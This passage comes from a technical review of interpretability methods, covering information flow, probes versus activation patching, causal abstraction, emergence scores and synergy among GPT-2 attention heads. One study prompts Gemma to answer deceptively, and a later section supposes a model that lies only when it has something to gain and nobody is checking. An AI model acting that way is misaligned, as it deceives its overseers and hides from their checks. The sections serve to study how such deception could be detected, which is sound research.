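Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, adapted this definition to trained networks. All the outgoing edges of a neuron carry the same activation, so they first measure the flow at the neuron V, taking the largest value over all sets V′ of neurons in its layer:

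F(V) = max I(M; X(V) | X(V′)).

The flow on an outgoing edge with weight w is |w| × F(V), a rule they describe as heuristic. Because V′ can be empty, F(V) includes information that a neuron shares with its neighbours, as well as unique and synergistic information.

### Two counterexamples

Venkatesh and colleagues give two examples in which the size of the flow through an edge or neuron does not predict how much pruning (deleting) it changes how the output depends on M.

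In one example, a neuron is strongly correlated with M, but all its outgoing weights are zero. Its flow is large, yet pruning it does not change the network's output. Multiplying by the weights corrects this case, since every outgoing edge then has zero flow. It would not help if the zero weights came one layer later.

In the other, a neuron carries no information about M but controls whether M reaches the output. For example, let M be a fair coin with values 0 and 1, and let W be an independent fair coin with values 0 and −2. The output is a ReLU neuron that adds them. When W is 0, the output equals M, and when W is −2, the output is 0 whatever M is. This is the AND gate again, so the output carries 0.311 bits about M. W has no M-information flow, because it is independent of M even given the rest of the layer. But pruning W makes the output always equal M, which raises its information about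 M to 1 bit.

These examples reflect a general result in causal inference, that observational data alone cannot always determine the effects of interventions. One alternative is to build the intervention into the measure. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) adopts a measure by Ay and Polani, also called information flow. It uses the probabilities that result from setting a variable instead of observing it, so it measures causal effect, but except in special cases it requires carrying out the interventions first.

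### Pruning biased networks

Since no guarantee is possible, Venkatesh and colleagues tested whether information flow predicts effects in practice. They trained small classifiers on biased data and tracked two messages, the correct label and a protected attribute such as a person's sex. They aimed to make the output depend less on the protected attribute without losing much accuracy.

They estimated the flows by training further classifiers to predict each message from the activations. If such a classifier is right a fraction a of the time about a variable with two equally likely values, then

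I ≥ 1 − H(a),

where H(a) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability a. An accuracy of 90 percent therefore guarantees at least 0.53 bits. To get conditional information, they subtracted one such estimate from another. The result is only an approximation, because the difference between two lower bounds isn't itself a lower bound.

The first test used synthetic data with three features. Two were informative about the label for only one of the two groups, and the third was equally informative for both. Venkatesh and colleagues trained 100 networks with three hidden neurons each, starting from different random weights, and pruned every edge in turn. In the first layer, the flow on an edge correlated at 0.35 with the resulting drop in accuracy and at 0.47 with the drop in bias. In the second layer, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.03.

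They then gradually weakened the edges or neurons with the highest ratio of bias flow to accuracy flow. Bias fell by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy by about 2. Choosing edges or neurons by the opposite ratio increased bias. In a small network trained on census data, the first-layer correlations were stronger, at 0.77 for accuracy and 0.52 for bias, and random pruning gave results between those of the two ratios.

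An edge's flow includes its weight, and deleting a large weight tends to have a large effect anyway, so the correlations don't show how much the information adds to the prediction. The results for whole neurons are better evidence because a neuron's ratio does not involve its weights, and pruning neurons generally worked better than pruning edges.

The relationship nearly disappeared in a network for handwritten digits with five hidden layers of six neurons. No correlation exceeded 0.19, and in the last layer the correlation for bias was 0.12 in the wrong direction. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that a single edge has little influence in a network of this size. The estimator may also have contributed, because to save time they used the Gaussian formula, which had given erratic results on the synthetic data. Pruning several neurons or edges together still produced a similar trade-off between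 bias and accuracy.

This is an early result in very small networks, and the method would be hard to scale up because the maximum in the definition is taken over every set of other neurons in the layer. There are 4 such sets in a layer of three neurons and 32 in a layer of six, but 2³⁰⁷¹ in one of GPT-2 small's MLPs.

Neuroscientists have tried to measure the information a brain uses more directly. *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant* (2017) introduces intersection information, the part of a neural response's information about a stimulus that also informs the animal's choice. The paper calculates it by applying partial information decomposition to the stimulus, the response and the choice, and it can never exceed the mutual information between any two of them. *MINT*, a toolbox for analysing neural recordings, applies the measure to the auditory cortex of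 mice telling tones apart.

This removes information unrelated to the choice, but the measure is still observational. Suppose two neurons both copy the stimulus, but only the second affects the choice, which it fully determines. The first neuron still gets the full score, because it always matches both the stimulus and the choice.

### What a probe can establish

Probes have a similar weakness, since later layers may not use the information a probe can decode. Barez and colleagues add that a flexible enough probe can succeed by exploiting noise even when the activations do not contain the information.

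Researchers have good remedies for the second problem, several of which Truong (2026) reviews in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*. Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can only memorise such labels, so its accuracy on them shows how much of its success on the real task might come from memorisation. Voita and Titov measured how many bits it takes to transmit the labels with the help of a probe, a number that rises if the probe needs a lot of capacity or many examples. At one layer, their probes reached similar accuracy on real and random labels (97.5 and 91.9 percent), but transmitting the real labels took 85 kilobits and the random ones 470.

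These checks make it more credible that the information is present. Elazar and colleagues tested whether a model uses it by removing it from the activations and measuring the change in behaviour, a method they called amnesic probing. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how important that property was for the task.

### A network that counts

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probing and activation patching in one network and found that information could be decodable without affecting the output, or affect the output without being decodable. They fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count up to ten black shapes on a grid, which it did perfectly on test images. A vision transformer of this kind keeps a vector for each image patch and one for a classification token (CLS), and makes its prediction from the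 CLS vector.

In the main example, one image contains a square and a rectangle, and the other contains only the square. Huang and Chang moved activations between the model's runs on the two images, one layer at a time, to see whether the predicted count changed. In early layers, inserting the rectangle's activations into the second run raised the count from 1 to 2, as expected. In the middle layers, inserting the square's activations also raised the count to 2, even though the second image already contained that square. The square's activations in those layers must therefore contain information about the rest of the image.

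They also trained linear probes to predict the count from a single object patch or from the CLS token:

| Activations | Probe's accuracy | Effect of patching |
|---|---|---|
| Object patches, middle layers | Low | Changes the count |
| Object patches, final layers | Above 90 percent | None |
| CLS token, middle layers | About 90 percent | None |
| CLS token, final layers | High | Changes the count |

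Huang and Chang's tentative explanation is that attention is still moving information from the object patches to the CLS token in the middle layers and has finished by the final ones.

The mismatches differ in how strongly they show that information goes unused. Information in the object patches in the final layers can't affect the prediction, because it has no route there after the last attention step. The CLS result in the middle layers is less clear. Later attention can write the original count back into the token after patching, so the lack of an effect doesn't show that the information there normally goes unused.

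Probe accuracy is low in the middle layers partly because the probe had a harder task than patching. The probe had to choose among ten counts after training on about 750 images, whereas patching only had to change the prediction from 1 to 2, and a vague signal may be enough for that. Tests with more objects support this explanation. When the source image had three objects, inserting the rectangle's activations into an image of the rectangle alone raised the count from 1 to 2, but never to 3. Huang and Chang found the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images, all with the same network.

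### The features behind a truth probe

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues made a finer comparison in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct in *Decodability is Not Causality* (September 2026). They told the model to answer deceptively when judging whether factual statements were true or false. An established probe, one direction in the residual stream, separates true from false statements almost perfectly at layer 20.

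They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into 16,384 features, then ranked the features both by how closely their directions matched the probe's and by how sensitive the model's answer was to a small change in each one. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common, although chance would give fewer than one.

Tiwari and colleagues then removed sets of 16 features and recorded how often the answer changed and how far the probe's reading moved:

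| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's reading | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Closest match to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Greatest sensitivity of the answer | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The features that best matched the probe's direction moved its reading more than three times as far as the features high in both rankings, but changed half as many answers. A feature's contribution to the reading is proportional to its match with the probe multiplied by its activation, so a feature that matches closely but is rarely active contributes little. Selecting features by their actual contribution had the largest effect on the answers.

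The paper's title overstates these results. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1 percent of answers, so that direction does affect the model. But the probe's weights alone do not show which features are responsible for the effect. The evidence also comes from only one layer of one model.

Removing the shared features did not make the model's answers more honest. Among 800 statements, it changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and 4 from "false" to "true", and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent. The imbalance is partly due to the model having originally answered "true" 710 times, but "true" answers also changed at a higher rate (12 percent) than "false" ones (4 percent).

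### Ablation that leaves the information in place

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) argues that it is often wrong to conclude from an ablation with no effect that a model ignores what a probe has found, because the ablation has not removed the information. Suppose a layer stores the same binary variable y in two coordinates, as (y, y), and a probe uses the first. Ablating that coordinate leaves (0, y). The original probe fails, but a new one can still read y from the second coordinate, and so can the rest of the network.

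Jiang studied small transformers and recurrent networks trained to track a changing state, such as whether a string so far contains an odd number of ones. After Jiang ablated the probe's direction, a newly trained probe recovered the original accuracy almost every time. In one network, the original probe was 98.7 percent accurate and the new one 98.8 percent.

To remove more of the information, Jiang repeatedly trained a probe and ablated its direction, until no linear probe beat chance or the set reached a limit of 100 directions. This reversed the conclusion drawn from ablating a single direction. On two of the tasks, ablating one direction had reduced the networks' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9 percent. Ablating the larger set reduced it by 78 to 98 percent in nine of ten combinations of network and task, while ablating equally many random directions reduced it by at most 4 percent.

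These results are more convincing as criticism of single-direction ablation than as evidence about how networks use information. In these tasks, the probes predicted the same label that the network had to output, and Jiang mostly erased it at the last layer. The network's output layer is close to a linear probe, so it is unlikely to succeed once linear probes fail. In one run, though, the network kept working after erasure had reduced the probes' accuracy to near chance, which suggests that information can survive in a nonlinear form.

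The criticism applies to several reports of unused information. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), linear probes decoded constraints from a puzzle-solving model, but ablating the constraints' directions had either a weak effect or about the same effect as ablating random directions. The model may not need these constraints, or it may also store them elsewhere.

Another test is to add a probe's direction to the model's activations, but a direction that is good for reading a variable may not be good for steering the model. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested six Pythia language models at eight stages of training. Probes could read the target variable almost perfectly from the earliest stage, but adding the probe's direction had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage. Xun treats this as a test of the assumption that the same direction works for both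 reading and steering, not as proof that steering is impossible.

### Information that a model underuses

A network can also use information to a greater or lesser degree. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) studied tone of voice in four language models that accept speech. Tone can make the same words a question or a statement, happy or sad. They measured usable information with linear probes, compared it with the models' answers, and then intervened on the same activations.

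To score the answers, they also tested each model on a transcript without the audio, and on a transcript with a written note about the tone. The score is

(result with audio − result with transcript) / (result with note − result with transcript),

so 100 percent means that hearing the tone helps as much as reading about it. In seven of eleven combinations of model and task, the tone was decodable from a late layer but the score fell well short. The extreme case was DeSTA2.5-Audio on questions and statements. Its activations contained the full 1 bit of usable information, but it answered "statement" every time and scored 0 percent.

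Peng and Nuchged then added the difference between the average activations for the two tones. This shifted the answer probabilities in the expected direction in all 18 combinations they tested. Replacing the activations with those from a recording in the opposite tone also had the expected effect. In Qwen2.5-Omni, adding enough of the difference raised the share of angry recordings that the model recognised from 37 to 100 percent.

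Later layers therefore respond to this information even when the final answer stays the same. An experiment that recorded only the chosen answer would miss this influence. In DeSTA2.5-Audio, a strong preference for "statement" seems to outweigh the information. But at high strengths, the intervention also caused the model to label some recordings in the other tone as angry or questioning, so it worked partly by biasing the model towards one answer.

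### What patching leaves open

Patching has the opposite limitation to probing, because it can show that a component matters without showing what information it carries. In the gate example, replacing W with its value from another run can change the output even though W contains no information about M. In the counting network, the square's activations in the middle layers affect the prediction, but they might carry a rough count, a signal that other objects exist, or something that changes how attention processes the rest of the image.

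Even the size of an effect does not belong to the component alone. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction,

where the interaction measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. It is positive for the AND arrangement described earlier, negative for OR and zero for addition. In the IOI circuit, negative interaction hides the backup name movers from noising. Denoising has its own blind spot and gives almost no effect for the duplicate-token heads, which need other heads to be active as well.

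How closely noising and denoising agree depends on the prompts and the model. When the corrupted prompt only swapped the names in GPT-2 small, the two methods' rankings of the heads had a correlation of 0.92. The correlation fell to 0.51 when the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names, and to 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. Effects are also not additive across components. Ablating all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while ablating only the 26 heads in the circuit lowered it by about 4.7.

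### From presence to use, and from use to role

Hu and colleagues propose a set of principles that researchers can apply repeatedly to move between these kinds of evidence. Every conclusion depends on how the researchers made the measurement.

To conclude that a network uses decodable information, researchers have to selectively remove or change that information and check that later activations or behaviour change as expected. Hu and colleagues give an example from human vision, where an object's category is decodable from many parts of the visual system but only some of these predict how people categorise it. Given Jiang's results, researchers also have to confirm the removal with a new probe before they interpret the lack of an effect.

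Showing that a network uses the information in a component does not establish the component's role. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover their song. The sudden silencing also disturbs other circuits, so the loss of song doesn't show that the region itself produces song. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation that a component supposedly performs and predicting what should change, when, and what should stay the same.

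One hypothesis about the counting network is that the square's activations carry the exact count. If so, patching them from an image with three objects into any other image should make the network predict 3. The similar test with the rectangle gave 2, which is evidence against an exact count in that case. The ablations of the synergistic core removed everything the heads write, synergistic or not, so they were not tests of this kind.

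Once several components have plausible roles, researchers need to find out how they depend on each other. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice preparing a movement. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant area in one hemisphere, its activity soon returned to the normal pattern, but when they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the movement was due. Each side could therefore preserve the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing only one side could not have shown.

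The last principle is to look for what stays the same across conditions and networks, and to reconsider the unit of explanation in light of it. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the algorithms found by circuit analysis remain fairly consistent over training and across model sizes, even when different components carry them out. In such cases the algorithm may be a better unit of explanation than the particular heads.

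## When a coarse description counts as an explanation

An algorithm is a coarser description of a network than a list of attention heads, and a synergy score can be even coarser. Leaving out detail is not a fault in itself. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers already have every low-level causal fact about a network in its weights and activations, yet still do not understand it.

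A coarse description may only summarise behaviour, as "GPT-2 small picks the right name 99.3 percent of the time" does for the indirect object identification (IOI) task. "The model finds the repeated name and outputs the other one" is just as short, but it also implies what should happen if someone changes the network's record of which name is repeated, so an experiment can prove it wrong.

### Marr's three levels

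The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for analysing a system that processes information. A cash register, the example used by He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), illustrates them. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic or representational level, it might use decimal digits, add the rightmost ones first and carry any excess to the left. At the implementation level, it consists of gears or silicon chips. Each level doesn't determine the one below it, since binary digits would give the same sums and either kind of hardware could represent the same digits.

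He and colleagues sort the tools of neuroscience and interpretability by level:

| Level | Question | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the system do, and what problem does this solve? | Behavioural experiments, models of the ideal solution |
| Algorithmic or representational | What steps does it take, and how does it encode the information? | Probes, information-theoretic measures, the geometry of activations |
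| Implementation | Which components carry out the steps? | Ablation, activation patching, tests of what single neurons or heads respond to |

In their view, most interpretability research so far answers implementation questions, and the computational level has had too little attention.

The place of information theory in this scheme is debatable. He and colleagues list it as an alternative to linear probes because it can trace information from one region to another and measure how much of it two regions share. A synergy score reveals less than a probe, since it identifies neither the information nor the step that uses it. The score limits which algorithms are possible but doesn't describe one. For example, if two heads carry information about the answer only in combination, any account in which each head supplies that information separately must be wrong.

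Researchers also draw the boundaries between Marr's levels differently. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) assign only the matrix multiplications and the chips that run them to the implementation level, and they say we know essentially everything about these. He et al. give another example, in which some image classifiers recognise objects by texture more than by shape. We can describe their task as recognising objects, with texture as the method, or as recognising textures. Marr's levels help to sort questions, but they don't provide a test of whether an answer is right.

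### Matching interventions at two levels

Causal abstraction provides a test of whether a network implements a given algorithm. It treats both as causal models and checks whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing its counterpart in the network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) proposes this as an account of what it means for a system to implement a computation.

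Their example comes from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs show the same relation, with both pairs matching or both differing. If each object is a 0 or a 1, an algorithm for this task needs three comparisons:

B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, and 0 otherwise

B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, and 0 otherwise

C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, and 0 otherwise

The network has the same four inputs, here called x₁ to x₄. Its first hidden layer computes

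h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

The sum h₁ + h₂ is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it differs, and h₃ + h₄ does the same for the second pair. The remaining layers compute

y = ReLU(|(h₁ + h₂) − (h₃ + h₄)| − 0.99 (h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄)),

and the answer is "same relation" if y is 0. The hypothesis is that B₁ corresponds to h₁ and h₂ together, and B₂ to h₃ and h₄ together.

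We can test it with a base input of (1, 0, 1, 1). The first pair differs and the second matches, so C is 0 in the algorithm. In the network, y is 0.01, so both give the answer "different relation". We then copy the second comparison into the base run from the source input (0, 0, 0, 1), whose second pair differs. In the algorithm, B₂ becomes 0, so both pairs count as differing and C changes to 1. In the network, h₃ stays 0 and h₄ becomes 1, so y is ReLU(0 − 1.98) = 0 and the answer also changes to "same relation".

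This procedure, called an interchange intervention, is activation patching plus a prediction of the result. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if the two agree for every such intervention. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues verified this agreement for a larger handmade network whose objects had three possible shapes. The network has 81 possible inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of a base and one source and 531,441 of a base and two sources.

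A wrong hypothesis fails the test even though the network answers every ordinary input correctly. Suppose the hypothesis is that B₂ corresponds to h₃ alone. In the example, h₃ is 0 in both runs, so copying it changes nothing, and the network still answers "different relation" when the algorithm predicts the opposite. Over all 256 combinations of base and source, the two agree in 176, or 69 percent, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses this rate of agreement, called interchange intervention accuracy, as a graded measure of faithfulness.

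In trained networks, a variable rarely corresponds to its own separate set of neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that no grouping of neurons matched the algorithm in a network trained on the pairs task. They found a match only after rotating the hidden layer, which describes the same activations along new axes. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, applies the test to language models similarly, matching each variable to features of a hidden vector, such as a set of directions.

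The more freedom researchers have to redescribe a network's activations, the easier it is to fit an algorithm to the network. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem, arguing that under a loose enough definition of implementation, far too many physical systems would count as running a given program. Sun and Toneva accordingly treat a good fit as necessary but not sufficient. In the small XOR networks described earlier, two different algorithms both passed the test perfectly. A successful test is therefore stronger evidence when researchers allow only simple mappings and also test rival algorithms.

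### When the whole predicts itself better than its parts do

Causal abstraction requires a hypothesis about the algorithm. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, propose a test that requires only recordings and a candidate variable V that describes the whole system. Their emergence score, which Rajpal and Goodman applied to their time-series network, is V's information about its own next value minus that of the parts Xᵢ, taken one at a time:

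Ψ = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xᵢ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁).

Suppose two bits are random at every step, except that their parity V (whether they are equal) never changes. The present parity determines the next one, so it gives 1 bit of information about it. Each bit alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1 under either parity, so it gives 0 bits. The score is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1.

Now suppose three units each hold a copy of one random bit that stays the same from step to step, and let V be that bit. V's current value predicts its next value perfectly, but so does each unit's, so the score is 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −2.

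This repeated subtraction of shared information can hide synergy. If the two systems are placed side by side and V consists of the copied bit and the parity, V carries 2 bits about its own future, the three copies carry 1 bit each, and the other two units carry none. The score is 2 − 3 = −1, although the parity is as synergistic as before. Rosas and colleagues therefore treat a positive score as sufficient for emergence and a negative one as inconclusive. They saw this problem in a simulated flock of ten birds, with the flock's centre as V. When the birds did not avoid each other, the centre was very predictable but the score was negative, because the individual birds predicted it too.

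*Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) corrects the score by adding the redundancy back in steps. The first step adds n − 1 times the information that all n parts share, which raises the score of the three copies from −2 to 0. In the combined system of five units, no information is shared by all five or by any four, so the first two steps change nothing. The third step covers groups of three and adds 2 for the information the copies share, which raises the score from −1 to +1. Each further step covers more groups and takes more computation.

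The correction also gives up an advantage of the original score, whose positive values don't depend on how redundancy is defined. Sas and colleagues used MMI in their tests. For two independent bits that each persist, with the pair as V, the original score is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. Under MMI, this system has 1 bit of redundancy, which raises the corrected score to +1, but under the definition of Bertschinger and colleagues the corrected score stays at 0. With MMI, the corrected score avoids some false negatives but introduces false positives.

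Even a reliable score would not be a causal test. Rosas and colleagues say that their theory concerns predictive power, and that "causal" should be understood in that sense for recorded data. Suppose a hidden third unit stores a bit and at each step produces two fresh visible bits whose parity matches it. The recordings look exactly like those of the first example, but flipping a visible bit does not change the next parity.

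| System | Ψ | Effect of changing V by intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Two bits that pass on their own parity | +1 | The next V changes |
| Two bits whose parity a hidden unit sets | +1 | None |
| Three persistent copies of one bit | −2 | The next V changes |

Attention heads recorded over successive tokens could resemble the second row, because the preceding text influences them at both steps. The copied bit in the third row is a good causal variable despite its negative score. Ψ therefore doesn't establish whether a coarse description explains anything. A positive score shows only that reading the parts one at a time would miss what V predicts.

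### How much an explanation can leave out

Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression. An equation and a starting position can replace a long table of a pendulum's positions, because the motion is regular. But an explanation has to compress in a way that people can use, whereas a zip file usually helps nobody understand its contents. Like Palumbo and colleagues, Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want an explanation's intermediate steps to match the network's own.

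A regularity may have exceptions. Suppose a network for the pairs task wrongly treats (1, 0) as a match whenever it is the second pair. The three comparisons then predict 12 of the 16 answers. A full table of answers predicts all 16 but explains nothing. The three comparisons plus a sentence about the exception also predict all 16, and this is probably the best account. This exception adds only one sentence, but a network with thousands of unrelated exceptions would need an explanation nearly as long as the table.

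Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the account without the exception may sometimes explain more than an exact one. With it, we can say that the network answers wrongly because it misrepresents the pair. If the algorithm included the exception, the same event would count as correct operation. Simpler algorithms may also predict better in general.

For safety, however, rare exceptions may matter most. Interchange intervention accuracy is an average over a chosen set of inputs and interventions, so an account that omits something the model does on one prompt in a million could still score 99.9999 percent on random prompts. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues mention an alternative measure that takes the largest discrepancy instead of the average. This is closer to what safety requires, but researchers have to find the worst case among all possible inputs.

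### The dispute over where to start

The difficulty of compressing a model into an explanation people can understand is central to Hendrycks and Hiscott's case against circuit research in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. They argue that if such a short explanation were adequate, the model itself could have been far smaller. Compression keeps the general pattern but loses the edge cases, where much of the risk lies. They think AI researchers should start from higher-level properties, as meteorologists do instead of following every molecule in the atmosphere.

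They also cite two results from Google DeepMind. The company reduced its work on sparse autoencoders after the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. An earlier DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, took months to find the components behind one task, and those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

They recommend representation engineering as an alternative, which Hendrycks has helped to develop. Its users strengthen or suppress the patterns of activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Representation engineering and information decomposition are top-down in different senses, so a success for one is not evidence for the other.

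The argument from size is strong against explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but weaker against explaining one behaviour at a time. For example, the rotation algorithm for modular addition takes a few lines, and the network performed better when only that part of its output remained, though this was a tiny network with a task from textbook mathematics. The argument from edge cases also applies to representation engineering, because a single direction for honesty is an even shorter summary than a circuit, and there's no obvious reason it should preserve more of the exceptions.

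In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, the philosophers and computer scientists Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the charge that the field is reductionist. Biologists study mechanisms in cells, organs and whole ecosystems, and none of these levels is the only mechanistic one. They argue that a network likewise has no single correct decomposition, and that researchers should judge each decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. This answers the complaint about reductionism but does not address the one about results.

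Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend mechanistic work in more detail, but acknowledge that it can succeed only if humans can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise, a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They also accept that a model may have memorised some answers or may rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb. Their disagreement with Hendrycks and Hiscott is therefore largely about whether dangerous behaviour comes from a model's general algorithms or from memorised answers and faulty rules, and the answer could differ between behaviours.

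According to He and colleagues, the levels are complementary because findings at one level limit the possible explanations at the others. They think starting from behaviour may sometimes lead to more general explanations, but they also cite the opposite view of the neuroscientist György Buzsáki. Buzsáki warns that everyday terms such as "memory" carry assumptions, and recommends documenting the hardware first, then asking what it could do.

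Sun and Toneva show how the two directions can support each other in practice. Their method estimates whether two models use the same algorithm without anyone describing that algorithm. It creates variants of each model by altering components outside the known circuit, then checks whether the two models' internal representations differ more from each other than from those of their own variants. On the IOI task, agreement averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between the two, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits. If the method holds up, an explanation of a small model could also apply to a larger one, though the method requires a circuit analysis first.

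### Would a model deceive in a rare situation?

Suppose a model lies only when it has something to gain and nobody is checking its answers, and one ordinary prompt in a million meets both conditions. How could researchers find this out?

At the computational level, researchers first have to decide what counts as deception, since a false statement may be an honest mistake. He and colleagues then recommend varying the prompts and the training systematically. Random testing would be a poor substitute, because if deception occurs in only one in a million prompts, a million random prompts would have a 37 percent chance of missing it. Systematic tests could reveal it quickly, but only if someone thinks of the right two conditions to test.

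Information decomposition could show that the lie depends on both conditions together, as in an AND gate. But over ordinary prompts, the entropy of whether the model lies is only about 0.00002 bits. No variable can carry more information than that about whether it lies, and estimation error would easily hide an amount that small. The researchers would need a dataset in which both conditions are common, so again they would need to suspect those conditions first. A synergy score for the whole network would probably look the same with or without this behaviour.

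At the algorithmic level, researchers could look for activations that represent whether anyone is checking. These may vary across many harmless prompts, so the researchers could find them without seeing the model lie. They could then copy the activations for "nobody is checking" into a run in which the model has something to gain. If its answer changed from true to false, they would have evidence of a disposition to lie before the situation arose. They would still have to check that the model sometimes produces that combination of activations by itself. If the answer stayed true, the model might be honest, or they might have copied the wrong activations.

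At the implementation level, circuit analysis could show which components carry the two signals and where they combine. That would matter for any attempt to remove the behaviour. A network can have several circuits for one task, so disabling the components the researchers found might leave the model able to lie using another circuit.

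## Using information theory to find and explain circuits

Researchers have tried to use information theory at several stages of circuit analysis. Some measure redundancy and synergy among attention heads whose roles they already know. Others use an information measure to search for the circuit. A third group uses the process that generates the training data to derive what the heads should compute.

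### Redundancy and synergy from ablations

Synergy scores calculated from recordings cannot show whether a network uses the information. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) calculate similar scores from interventions. Their method, Stochastic Hi-Fi, ablates different combinations of units and measures the network's loss each time.

Let L(C) be the loss when the units in the set C work normally and all the other units under study have replacement values. Restoring unit i then brings a gain of

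gain(i | C) = L(C) − L(C ∪ {i}).

The gain depends on which other units are working. Let πᵢ be the gain when C is empty. The three scores are

Uᵢ = smallest gain over all C

Rᵢ = πᵢ − Uᵢ

Sᵢ = largest gain over all C − πᵢ

and they add up to the largest gain. The table applies them to the arrangements of two components described earlier, with a loss of 1 when the behaviour is absent and 0 when it is fully present.

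| Arrangement | Gain if the other is ablated | Gain if the other works | U | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Addition | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The first gain corresponds to denoising and the second to noising, so for two components the method compares these two gains. With more components it also covers every case in between, which lets it detect synergy in larger groups. For an XOR of three inputs, Aghilar and colleagues prove that standard methods, which give each pair of inputs one signed score, produce either 0 or a misleading 0.25 or −0.25. Their method gives each input an S of 0.5, the whole reduction in squared error. But an XOR of two inputs also gives 0.5, so the score doesn't show how many inputs have to work together.

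For a pair of units, they compare the gain from restoring both with the sum of the two separate gains:

Δᵢⱼ(C) = L(C ∪ {i}) + L(C ∪ {j}) − L(C ∪ {i,j}) − L(C).

The pair's synergy is the largest positive value of Δ over all sets C, and its redundancy is the absolute value of the most negative Δ. Either score is zero if Δ never takes the corresponding sign.

### Ten heads of the IOI circuit

Aghilar and colleagues applied this to ten heads from the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small: three name movers, four S-inhibition heads, one induction head, one duplicate-token head and one previous-token head. Ten heads have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, few enough to test them all. The loss was the negative logit difference. To ablate a head, they replaced its output with its average over sentences without a repeated name. The table shows the results for some pairs of roles.

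| Roles | Pairs of heads | Mean synergy | Mean redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Induction and previous-token | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Two name movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |

This agrees well with the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced by hand. The induction head uses the output of a previous-token head and passes its own output to the S-inhibition heads. Heads that depend on each other in this way should be synergistic. The duplicate-token and induction heads both detect the repeated name, so each can partly replace the other.

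The scores are measured in logit difference, not bits. Each pair's score is the strongest interaction found across the 256 combinations of the other eight heads. The 0.383 is the mean of four such maximums, so the typical interaction could be much smaller. Even this mean is only about 11 percent of the full model's logit difference of 3.56.

The zeros are more informative, because a maximum of zero rules out an interaction of that kind in every combination. The joint gain from the duplicate-token and induction heads never exceeded the sum of their separate gains, and the joint gain from the induction and S-inhibition heads almost never fell below the sum of theirs. The direction of these interactions therefore hardly depends on which of the other eight heads are working, though the size may.

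Some of the paper's descriptions do not match its numbers. It describes pairs of heads with the same role as dominated by redundancy, but both kinds of same-role pair in its table have more synergy than redundancy. It also reports a synergy minus redundancy of 0.193 for the most synergistic pair, an induction head and an S-inhibition head, but a higher average, 0.380, for the four pairs of that kind.

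### Is head 10.0 invisible to patching?

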